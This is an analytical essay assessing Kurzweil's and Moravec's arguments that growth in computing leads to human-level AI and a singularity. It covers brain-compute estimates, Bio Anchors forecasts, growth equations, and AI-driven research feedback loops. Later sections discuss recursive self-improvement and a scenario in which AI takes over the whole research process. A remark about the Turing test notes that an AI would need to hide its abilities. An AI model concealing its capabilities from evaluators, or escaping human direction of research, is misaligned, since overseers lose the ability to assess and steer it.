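Revenue figures from 2026 support the first part of this argument. Axios reported in September, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annualised revenue was near $70 billion, compared with more than $20 billion for 2025. Reuters reported in August, citing a single source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion. If both reports are right, demand has grown at least as fast as spending on machines.

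Revenue is still far from covering the investment. If equipment lasts five years, the four companies have to earn about $145 billion a year to recover the $725 billion planned for 2026, before paying for electricity and staff or making a profit. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic is slightly less than that, and both have other costs. The four companies also earn money from cloud computing and advertising that isn't included in those figures. But they still have to recover what they spent in earlier years, and each larger annual budget adds to the amount.

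Even if customers cover the full cost, the size of the economy limits what they can pay. At 77% growth a year, the four companies' capital spending would pass a tenth of current American output in 2029. The limit would rise quickly only if AI made the whole economy grow much faster, which would probably require machines that could do most human work. Growth in computing beyond that limit would therefore depend on the human-level AI it is supposed to produce.

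## Does enough computing produce human-level AI?

If growth in computing will eventually depend on human-level AI, the argument needs a reason to think that computing can produce it. Proponents usually rely on a comparison with the brain. They estimate how many calculations per second a human brain performs, find the year when $1,000 will buy a computer that fast, and expect human-level AI soon afterwards. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of Kurzweil's 2005 book, his date of 2045 for the singularity comes largely from extrapolating hardware trends and guessing how much machine computation it would take to transform society.

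In 2001 Kurzweil called hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level AI, and in the talk that Edge published he said the software was the more controversial part. He expected scientists to get the software by copying the brain. His argument therefore needs a sound estimate of how much computing the brain does and a realistic way to get the software.

### How much computing does a brain do?

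Brains don't execute instructions, so researchers estimate their speed indirectly. Moravec, the roboticist whose data Nordhaus used, started from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understand its job unusually well. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot's vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10⁶ × 10 × 100, or a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, multiplied by 100,000 and got 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

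Multiplying by 100,000 is the risky step because it assumes that the rest of the brain uses its tissue much as the retina does. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that he first scaled up by the number of neurons and got 10¹³. He switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina. In the early 1970s, he had counted switching operations and got 10¹². His estimates thus differ by up to a factor of 100.

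In 2001, Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power from its number of connections. He multiplied 10¹¹ neurons × 10³ connections per neuron × 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second (cps). *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* gives two figures. Functional simulation, which imitates what each region of the brain does, would take about 10¹⁶ cps. Simulating the behaviour of every neuron and connection in detail would take 10¹¹ neurons × 10³ connections per neuron × 10² signals per second × 10³ calculations per signal, or 10¹⁹ cps. Kurzweil's forecasts use the lower figure.

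The most thorough study is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. One method multiplies the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections by 0.1 to 1 signals per second and 1 to 100 operations per signal, which gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s).

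Much of the gap between this method's estimate and Kurzweil's comes from the number of signals assumed in each. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, and most fire far less often.

Another of Carlsmith's methods uses Landauer's minimum energy for erasing a bit. The brain's 20 watts could power at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second at body temperature, which suggests an upper limit on its computation. In a summary for Open Philanthropy, the foundation that commissioned the work, he judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance on tasks, given the right software.

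Some researchers think the requirement is much higher. The computer scientist Tim Dettmers estimated it at 10²¹ FLOP/s and concluded that human-level AI was out of reach for this century. In reply, *comments on the singularity is nowhere near* calls the question open, because the computing power that today's most brain-like programs need is little evidence of what engineers could achieve with industrial investment.

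The table shows how much the choice matters. It is based on the 1.3 × 10¹⁴ cps per $1,000 that Kurzweil reported for 2023 and on price-performance growth of 49% a year, Epoch AI's estimate for AI chips. It also relies on the generous assumption that calculations, instructions and floating-point operations are equal.

| Brain estimate, per second | Source | When $1,000 buys it |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | Moravec, 1998 | by 2023 |
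| 10¹⁵ | Carlsmith, 2020 | about 2028 |
| 10¹⁶ | Kurzweil, 2005, functional simulation | about 2034 |
| 10¹⁹ | Kurzweil, 2005, detailed simulation | about 2051 |
| 10²¹ | Dettmers | about 2063 |

Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that errors of several orders of magnitude would shift his prediction by only a small number of years. If price-performance doubles every year, a tenfold error shifts the prediction by 3.3 years. At Epoch AI's doubling time of 1.7 years, the shift is 1.7 × log₂10, or about 5.6 years. The range of brain estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ then corresponds to almost 23 years, which makes a forecast of 2029 meaningless if the brain estimate is its only support.

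Kurzweil has also lowered his estimate of the brain's computing speed a hundredfold, to 10¹⁴ cps, according to a review of his 2024 book. The new estimate is reasonable, since it matches Moravec's. By Kurzweil's own figures, computing at that speed cost about $770 in 2023, which would meet his 2005 forecast that $1,000 would buy a brain's worth of computing by then. But he based that forecast on his original estimate, and $1,000 of computing in 2023 fell short of it by a factor of 77.

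In a radio interview with Science Friday, he gave a still lower estimate of "about a trillion calculations per second". He also put current hardware at 135 billion, and if that is the rate per dollar, a trillion costs about $7. On that estimate, a lack of hardware can't explain why human-level AI hasn't arrived.

### Fast machines came first

Computers have already passed several of these thresholds. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec predicted that by about 2010 there would be human-level AI and supercomputers that could perform 10 trillion operations per second, his estimate for the brain at the time. By 2004, Virginia Tech had exceeded that speed by connecting 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million, but human-level AI had not arrived by 2010.

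In 2001 Kurzweil expected supercomputers to reach his higher threshold, 2 × 10¹⁶ cps, by 2010. China's Tianhe-2 passed that speed in 2013, but its owners had no program that could make it think like a person.

Moravec said the delay occurred because AI researchers didn't have access to such machines. By his account, their computers stayed at about a million instructions per second for decades, and when ordinary research computers got faster in the 1990s, robots began to succeed at tasks such as driving long distances. He expected cheap machines to reach 10¹⁴ instructions per second in the 2020s, but in *Rise of the Robots* he expected robots with that much computing to start rivalling human intelligence only by 2050.

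Moravec's adviser John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, believed that computers were already fast enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. He joked that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. The history of neural networks shows that Moravec was much closer to the truth.

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil recalls visiting the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt in 1964. Rosenblatt had built a single-layer neural network that recognised printed letters but failed when their size or font changed. He told Kurzweil that feeding the output of one layer into another would solve the problem, but he hadn't tried it. In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that single-layer networks could not do certain simple tasks, and most of the funding for this research had disappeared by the time Rosenblatt died in 1971.

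Between that proof and Minsky's death in 2016, the price-performance of computing rose about 2.8 billion-fold by Kurzweil's count, and networks with a hundred layers became practical. Kurzweil compares the early networks to Leonardo da Vinci's flying machines, which had to wait for lighter materials. The comparison is fair, but researchers also needed large collections of examples to learn from and an efficient way to adjust the weights in many layers at once. Such a method became widely known only in 1986. Neither faster hardware nor these two developments would have achieved much alone.

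### Where would the software come from?

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (October 2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed Kurzweil's timetable. They accepted that hardware might keep improving, but according to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they thought getting the software would require understanding the brain in detail, duplicating it, or building something equivalent from scratch. They considered none of these likely by 2045.

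Their main reason was what they called the complexity brake. As scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories, so each advance is harder than the one before. Kling's *The Complexity Brake* quotes at length their contrast between the brain and a computer. A computer has billions of identical transistors, while evolution shaped each structure in the brain for a particular purpose, so understanding one structure helps little with the next. Chip development faces the same kind of brake, since each doubling of transistor counts has taken more researchers.

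In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen and Greaves had cited only his 2001 essay and ignored the arguments in his book. He mainly argued that the brain can't be as complicated as they suggested, because its design has to fit in the genome. Human DNA holds about 800 million bytes. Much of it is repetitive, and he estimated that it would compress to about 50 million bytes, smaller than many commercial programs. He concluded that the trillions of connections in an adult brain must come from repeated patterns and from learning.

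This is a good reply to the claim that every structure needs its own explanation, but it doesn't show that anyone can find the design quickly, because a short program can be very hard to discover. The genome also directs the growth of cells rather than containing a wiring diagram. Working out a brain from it would require a detailed understanding of biology, and the complexity brake applies to gaining that understanding.

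Kurzweil also denied that software improves slowly. He cited a planning problem that would have taken a computer 82 years to solve in 1988 and about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. He had earlier cited speech recognition in Edge's *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT*. In 1985, $5,000 bought a program that knew 1,000 words and couldn't follow continuous speech, while by the time he wrote, $50 bought a much better one. The planning problem is the better evidence, because speech programs also benefited from faster computers. But neither example shows how fast software for general intelligence will improve.

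The AI researcher Drew McDermott had raised a more basic doubt in *Kurzweil's argument for the success of AI* (2006) about whether Kurzweil's trends gave any real assurance that AI would succeed. Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build human-level AI, replied in *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity* (2007). He found McDermott's arguments inadequate but described Kurzweil's idea of copying the brain as only one plausible scenario among several. Goertzel thereby conceded a lot, since calling a scenario plausible doesn't establish when it will happen.

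Later developments count against both sides of the exchange. Developers built the AI systems of 2026 without a detailed understanding of the brain, so the complexity brake on neuroscience didn't stop them. They didn't scan brains either, though Kurzweil had called this the most compelling route in 2001. He expected blood-cell-sized robots to be able to scan brains from the inside by 2030. But he also mentioned a second route, which was to train large neural networks and have them read the world's books and articles. This is roughly how developers train language models. Kurzweil predicted that computers would read and understand text on their own in the 2010s, and language models began to do something like it at the end of that decade.

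### Yudkowsky's case against biological estimates

Yudkowsky thinks human-level AI could come soon, but he rejects predicting when by comparing it with living things. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) is an imaginary dialogue with Moravec and later forecasters. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means human-level AI.

He says the arrival of human-level AI depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing they need at each level of knowledge. Only the first can be extrapolated from a graph. He illustrates the problem with a mock law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the Earth drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could use it to predict when the Earth would be destroyed, because nobody knows the current minimum.

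Yudkowsky also argues that a good enough designer should be able to build human-level AI that needs fewer operations than the brain uses. Neurons are so slow that the brain can complete only about 100 sequential steps in the time it takes to recognise an object. A fast chip can imitate the brain's slow parallel steps by doing them in sequence, but a thousand slow processors can't in general imitate a fast sequential computation.

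Language models give this some support. A model with 400 billion weights does about 800 billion operations per token, so it needs only 8 × 10¹² operations per second to write ten tokens a second, faster than most people talk. That is less than a hundredth of Carlsmith's estimate for the brain.

An estimate based on the brain can be too low for training an AI, even though it can be too high for running one. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second completes about 10²⁴ in 30 years, or about a billion seconds. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023. That is about twenty times as many as the brain performs in 30 years, yet GPT-4 could not do most human jobs.

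Yudkowsky's main target was a more elaborate forecast by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. In 2020 she estimated how much computing it would take to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used several biological comparisons, or anchors, ranging from the learning of one human lifetime to all the computation in animal brains during evolution. For the anchors in between, she estimated how much training a network running at about the speed of a brain would need, depending on whether it learned from tasks that last seconds or years. She weighted the results and compared them with forecasts of spending, chip prices and algorithms. According to *Biological Anchors*, a review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, she put the chance of transformative AI at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

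Yudkowsky objected that researchers would probably discover a different and cheaper method before anyone could afford the computing that the anchors implied. Defenders replied that the method was meant to set a rough upper bound on the date, because if brute-force training becomes affordable by some year, any cleverer method would only bring AI sooner. That reply is sound, but it makes the forecast much less informative, since an upper bound doesn't show how much sooner AI might arrive. By 2022 Cotra had moved her own even-odds date earlier, to 2040.

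### Computing or algorithms?

In a 2025 review, John Crox partly tested the forecast by comparing a later version of the model with Epoch AI's data. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 follow-up on the same blog, draws on his review. The key quantity is effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. A new method that needs half as many operations to reach the same result doubles effective compute.

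Cotra had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year. It grew about 10.7-fold a year, because computing grew 3.6-fold and better algorithms multiplied that by 3.0. She was close on spending and chip prices but ignored the growing length of training runs. Her larger mistake was expecting algorithms to improve by only about 30% a year instead of 200%.

She had based that number mainly on a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that the computing needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, had fallen by a factor of 44 by 2019, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because it has no single benchmark for researchers to aim at. Later work suggested the opposite, that efficiency improves faster on hard tasks at the frontier than on easy ones researchers have already mastered. Cotra had warned that she had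 spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model, and the blogger nostalgebraist had pointed to this as a weakness.

Increasing effective compute by a factor of 10¹², roughly the distance the review describes, takes about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and under 12 years at 10.7-fold. When Crox put the measured rates into the later version of the model, the forecast date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030. This corrects the forecast but doesn't confirm the method, because nobody has yet built the AI whose requirements the anchors are supposed to estimate.

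Recent progress broadly supports those who expected more computing to produce more capable AI. As the review notes, progress since 2020 has come mostly from larger training runs, which improved results predictably, and no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky expected has appeared. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. By its figures, this time horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, tested in March 2026. The tasks are mostly software work that is easy to score, so the measure is less informative about jobs with vague goals. Even so, Allen and Greaves would hardly have expected a general-purpose language program to do two days of a programmer's work.

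However, developers trained these systems in data centres that cost billions, whereas Kurzweil's forecasts concern what $1,000 buys. Moravec's 1974 proposal was closer to what happened. He wanted an Apollo-scale effort, costing a few billion dollars, to connect a million of Intel's new single-chip computers and use the machine to develop the algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, better algorithms account for about 46% of the growth in effective compute, larger budgets and longer training runs for about 37%, and price-performance, improving 1.49-fold a year, for only about 17%.

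The division between computing and algorithms is also less clear than such percentages suggest. An earlier estimate held that algorithms had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tested the main innovations on small networks and could explain a gain of less than tenfold. Most of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind current language models. Its advantage over older networks grows with the amount of computing, so a developer with little computing would have gained far less from it.

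This finding partly supports both sides. Algorithms contributed a great deal, as the critics said they must, but much of their value appeared only because computing had grown. Extrapolating the 3.0-fold rate is therefore risky, since algorithms may improve more slowly if growth in computing slows.

A more capable AI model has occasionally taken less computing to train than its predecessor. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, than to train the less capable GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. GPT-4.5 was a very large network trained mainly to predict text. For GPT-5, OpenAI got more from additional training on problems with checkable answers, which it could apply to a smaller network. Epoch AI expected this to be an exception, because developers would soon scale up the additional training as well.

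### How good is Kurzweil's record?

Kurzweil told Science Friday that a chart of price-performance led him to the right date for human-level AI when other experts thought it was a century or more away. His supporters often cite his forecasting record. *Machines of Loving Grace* reports that he graded his own predictions in 2010 and found 86% of them accurate, while independent estimates are much lower.

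The difference comes largely from the scoring method. Kurzweil listed 147 predictions for 2009 and was the only person to judge them. He rated 115 as entirely correct and another 12 as essentially correct, a category that included things that were about to happen.

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, organised an independent assessment of the predictions for 2009 in Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He divided them into 172 statements, and nine volunteers rated samples of these on a five-point scale. Of their 531 ratings, 42% were true or weakly true, 43% were false or weakly false, and the rest were undecided. Armstrong considered this a good result for forecasts made ten years ahead, since many of the statements were specific and would have sounded unlikely in 1999. He and two colleagues discuss the assessment in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous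 AI predictions* (2014).

In 2020 he repeated the exercise with the same book's predictions for 2019. 34 volunteers rated 105 statements, and in more than half of about 3,000 ratings they judged the statement plainly false. Kurzweil's predictions were much less accurate twenty years ahead than ten. His prediction for 2029, from the same book, was made thirty years ahead.

These assessments don't settle whether that prediction is right. The statements range from telephones to teaching, and the share that is true depends on how an assessor divides them. Some of the misses described technology that arrived a few years late, but a delay still counts against a prediction that only gives a date.

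In a timeline published by Computerwoche, a German trade magazine, Kurzweil listed intermediate steps toward human-level AI. He expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2020, computers to simulate an entire human brain in 2025, and machines to match human intelligence in range and subtlety in 2030. The first two didn't happen. In 2024 scientists published the complete wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain. If human-level AI does arrive around 2029, Kurzweil's date will be right even though the steps he derived it from were wrong. Bigger budgets and better algorithms will have made up for the slow growth in price-performance and the missing brain simulation.

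### How does 2029 compare with other forecasts?

Kurzweil predicts that by 2029 an AI will pass a Turing test, in which a judge exchanges text with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. AI has already passed easy versions of the test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen told GPT-4.5 to play a particular kind of person, and judges took it for the human in 73% of five-minute conversations.

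Kurzweil has a much harder test in mind, the one in his bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. Under the bet's rules, each of three judges spends two hours with every contestant, and the AI must seem at least as human as most of the human contestants. Kurzweil notes that the AI would have to hide many of its abilities, since instant answers to hard mathematics problems would give it away. He thinks that by the time an AI can pass, it will far exceed the best humans in most fields.

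Other forecasters set different thresholds, and their dates vary accordingly.

| Forecaster | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | An AI passes a long, strict Turing test | by 2029 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes a text-based Turing test, does well on a school mathematics exam and a language test, and quickly learns an old video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system passes a two-hour Turing test with images and sound, assembles a model car, and does well on exam and programming questions | October 2032 |
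| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Same | 2047 |

The website Metaculus combines predictions from volunteers, and each of its two dates reflects about 1,800 or 1,900 people as of July 2026. The dates are four years apart mostly because one requires a harder test and a model car task that needs a robot. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts, as well as superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the dates in the table apply only if that happens. When the other 20% is included, the date with even odds is later than 2050.

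Kurzweil's date is close to the Metaculus forecasts and about twenty years earlier than the expert panel's. The panel's definition explains some of the difference, because one occupation that is hard to automate is enough to delay the date. The experts may also be too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

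The AI Futures Project, a small research group known for detailed scenarios of rapid progress, bases its forecasts on METR's time horizons instead of brain estimates. Its forecasters guess that AI will begin to seriously speed up AI research once it can handle tasks that take a person a few weeks to a few months. In April 2026 they estimated that the horizon doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, it would grow from 16 hours in March 2026 to three working weeks in early 2027 and three working months by early 2028.

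That threshold concerns only research on AI, which is much narrower than the full range of human work. The extrapolation also needs reliable measurements, and METR considers its results above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few long tasks. The figure of a few weeks to a few months is a guess about how much will be enough, as is Moravec's estimate for the brain.

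## Would human-level AI and faster computers produce a singularity?

The last step of the singularity argument depends on AI speeding up AI research, and the AI Futures Project's forecasts depend on when that will begin. If people keep improving computers at a steady rate, machines may eventually surpass human ability, but this won't cause runaway progress. Runaway progress requires better machines to shorten the time to the next improvement by enough to outweigh its greater difficulty.

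### Growth that reaches infinity

Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers, as in Kurzweil's equations. Suppose W starts at 1 and at first grows by 10% a year. Its later growth depends on how much the yearly addition increases as W increases.

If the addition is proportional to W, then dW/dt = 0.1·W and growth is exponential, with W = e^(0.1t). If it is proportional to W², then dW/dt = 0.1·W² and growth is hyperbolic, with W = 1/(1 − 0.1t), whose denominator reaches zero after ten years. Double-exponential growth, which Kurzweil expects, lies between the two. For example, dW/dt = 0.1·W·(1 + ln W) produces it.

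| Years from start | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.7 | 5.4 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 5.6 | infinite |
| 20 | 7.4 | 595 | – |
| 30 | 20 | 194 million | – |

In the hyperbolic case, W takes five years to double, then two and a half, then one and a quarter. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into ten years.

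Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, worked out what happens under the general rule dW/dt = 0.1·W^a as a approaches 1 from above. The singularity still occurs, but later. With an initial growth rate of 10% a year, it comes after 10 years if a is 2, 20 years if a is 1.5, 100 years if a is 1.1 and 1,000 years if a is 1.01. If a is exactly 1, it never comes. If a is below 1, the growth rate falls over time. For example, if a is 0.5, W is only 2.25 after ten years and its growth rate has dropped from 10% to 6.7%.

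As Kurzweil objects, matter and energy would run out before any real quantity could follow the hyperbolic curve to its end. The exponent still matters because, when it is above 1, the growth rate rises with W, and the process speeds up until something outside the equation stops it.

### Moravec's equations

Four years earlier, Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, used similar mathematics to ask what happens when computers take over research from people. He assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computer speed V by the same factor, so V = e^W, where W is the amount of knowledge. He chose his units so that people alone add one unit of knowledge per unit of time.

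If people do all the work, dW/dt = 1, so knowledge (W) grows linearly and computing speed (V) grows exponentially, as in an ordinary Moore's law. If computers do all the work and produce knowledge in proportion to their speed, dW/dt = V. The solution is then V = −1/t, which goes to infinity at time zero.

Moravec thought the most realistic case was a mixture, in which people keep working at their old pace while computers gradually overtake them. Then dW/dt = 1 + V, and V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1). For a long time this looks like Moore's law, because V is tiny compared with the 1 that represents people's contribution. The table gives the time left before the singularity, assuming speed originally doubled every 18 months.

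| Computers' contribution compared with people's | Time left |
|---|---|
| 1% | 10 years |
| 10% | 5.2 years |
| Equal | 18 months |
| Ten times as large | 2.5 months |

So on these assumptions the singularity arrives exactly one old doubling time after computers contribute as much as people do.

Moravec called the first assumption, V = e^W, "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect, and because searching a larger store of knowledge takes more computing. He then tried weaker versions. V = e^√W still produced a singularity, while V = W produced only exponential growth. V = W², which would hold if both the speed of each computer and the number of computers grew in proportion to knowledge, gave W = tan(t), which reaches infinity when t is π/2. To his surprise, the dividing line between exponential growth and a singularity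 lay between V = W and V = W².

Moravec's first equation also has a problem that he didn't discuss. In it, a constant number of people produces a steady Moore's law, but chipmakers needed more and more researchers to sustain that pace. Like Kurzweil's equations, Moravec's have no term for this growing difficulty.

They do show what Klien's steady doubling lacks. The singularity in them comes entirely from the added V, the computers' own contribution to research.

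### Computers programming computers

Klien named two loops that might supply the V. Under the heading "Computers Programming Computers", the Lifeboat Foundation article quotes Jensen Huang on software that learns something on one device and passes it to all the others by wireless update. This lets software learn from more data, but it doesn't involve a program writing a better program, so the loop named in the heading mostly did not exist in 2016.

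Google DeepMind has since built something closer to it. In AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, a language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting points for the next round. Google reported that AlphaEvolve sped up one of the main calculations in training its Gemini models by 23%, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to assign jobs to machines, which recovered 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so this is a loop in which a model reduced the time needed to train its successors. But at 1% each, it would take about 70 such improvements to halve the training time.

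These are Google's own figures. The method also needs a test that a computer can run quickly. A faster calculation is easy to check, but it is much harder to tell whether a new training idea will improve a model a hundred times larger.

### Computers designing chips

For the other loop, Klien pointed to an Nvidia supercomputer, then the 28th fastest in the world, that the company was using to train neural networks to help its engineers. He thought chips were now so complicated that they were probably very inefficient, and that better optimisation could bring "massive speedups". He also noted that programs had helped to design chips since the mid-1970s. This weakens his argument, because the research needed for each doubling had kept growing despite that help.

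AlphaChip, another Google system, is the best-known attempt to strengthen it. It places the large blocks of a chip so that the wires between them are short. In *Nature* in 2021, Google's researchers reported that AlphaChip took under six hours to produce layouts at least as good as those that took engineers months. Google has used it for several generations of its AI chips. For the TPU v6e, the chip with the best price-performance in Epoch AI's data, the company says AlphaChip placed 25 blocks with wires 6.2% shorter than those in its engineers' layout.

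Other specialists dispute how good the method is. A team led by Andrew Kahng at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt it and found in 2023 that an older optimisation technique and a commercial design program often did better. Google replied that the team had used far less computing and had not first trained AlphaChip on earlier chips. *Nature* reviewed Google's paper and let it stand with an addendum. Outsiders can't settle the dispute because Google keeps its TPU layouts secret. Even on Google's figures, the gain is small. Shortening wires by 6.2% saves at most about 6% of the energy used to drive them, while doubling performance every 18 months requires gains of 59% a year from all sources combined.

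Labour savings look larger. Bill Dally of Nvidia said in 2022 that adapting the company's library of basic circuits to a new manufacturing process used to take about ten people most of a year, and that a program now did it in a few days on a few GPUs. Two of AlphaChip's creators, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, have founded a company called Ricursive Intelligence to automate much more of chip design. Investors reportedly valued it at $4 billion in January 2026. That valuation reflects their hopes, and the company has yet to show a chip that improves on the best human designs.

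### How long one cycle takes

In 2025, Forethought, a research group in Oxford, distinguished three feedback loops, in which AI can improve the software it runs on, the design of chips, or the factories that make them. A better training method can go into the next model within weeks or months. A new chip takes a couple of years, including months in the factory. A new factory takes several years to build.

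These delays matter as much as the size of each gain. If each pass through any of the loops made AI 20% better, AI would improve by 107% a year with a three-month software cycle, about 10% with a two-year chip cycle, and about 5% with a four-year factory cycle. That is why most recent work on a possible intelligence explosion focuses on software.

The oldest argument that Moore's law leads to a singularity is about chips. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, traces it to the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff and quotes a version by Yudkowsky. If computing speed doubles every two years of research, and AIs running on those computers take over the research, the next doubling takes two years, the one after that takes one year, and the one after that takes six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four, so computing speed would become infinite after four years. Hutter remarks that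 Moore's law would then predict its own breakdown by acceleration, while most people expect it to break down by slowing.

The argument fails if any part of the cycle doesn't speed up with the computers. Suppose each two-year cycle consists of 18 months of thinking and 6 months of manufacturing. The thinking time halves with each doubling, so the cycle shrinks from 24 months to 15, then 10.5, but never below 6. Growth therefore becomes exponential again, without a singularity. Performance would still quadruple every year, far faster than at any time in the history of computing. Faster designers might also find faster ways to manufacture, but each new method would first have to be built and tested at the old speed.

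### How much of AI research does AI do?

Companies now publish figures on the software loop, which they call recursive self-improvement. In a research note, METR (2026) observes that some people use the term for any feedback in which AI helps improve AI, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI research without humans. People who say that recursive self-improvement has begun may mean only that AI is helping to improve AI.

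The table lists the main measurements. Several come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) discusses most of the others.

| Measure | Figure | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's new code that Claude wrote, May 2026 | over 80% | Anthropic |
| Code added per Anthropic engineer per day, 2024 to spring 2026 | up about 8-fold | Anthropic |
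| Research decisions on which Claude did better than researchers, April 2026 | 64%, from 50% for 2025 models | Anthropic |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads", August 2026 | 26%, from under 1% in February | Anthropic, with its own models as raters |
| Gain in productivity, Anthropic staff | about 4-fold | Staff estimates |
| Gain in productivity, technical workers surveyed by METR | 1.4- to 2-fold | Workers' estimates |
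| Share of OpenAI's research computing that goes to running its coding agents, first half of 2026 | up 100-fold | OpenAI |

All seven estimates are self-reported, by companies or by workers, and people are poor judges of their own speed. In 2025 METR had experienced programmers do tasks with or without AI, chosen at random for each task. AI made them 19% slower, although they believed it had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but there is still reason to distrust self-reported estimates. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines a risk report by Anthropic, objects to relying on staff surveys for this reason. It also warns that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

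Amount of code is a poor measure too, because someone has to check the code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, an example of Amdahl's law. The same law applies to the 26%. If Claude did that share of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go only 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Anthropic has found no sustained twofold acceleration of its progress.

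A share that rises from under 1% to 26% in six months could soon be much higher. According to The Decoder, Anthropic considers three futures. Progress may stall, which the company thinks is unlikely because its curves are not flattening. People may keep setting the direction while a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or more, which is the path Anthropic believes it is on. Or AI may take over the whole process.

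### Is the loop strong enough?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* is the most careful attempt to use such figures to answer the question. In it, nine economists ask under what conditions AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing stayed the same. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, which corresponds to an exponent above 1 in the growth equation.

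Their calculation follows one cycle of the loop, starting with researchers doubling the efficiency of AI algorithms. In Epoch AI's data, that doubling adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The more capable model then helps with research. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled every year, which suggests that research effort must double for each doubling of efficiency to take no longer than the last. So the loop sustains itself only if the 4.5-point gain doubles research effort, which means each point must raise it by about 15%.

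Cunningham and colleagues then estimate how much each point has raised productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. If Anthropic's staff are right about a 4-fold gain, each point has raised productivity by about 9%, since 9% growth compounded over 16 points is about 4-fold. That is below the threshold, and the economists think the 4-fold figure is too high. The 1.4- to 2-fold range from METR's survey would mean a gain of only 2 to 4% per point.

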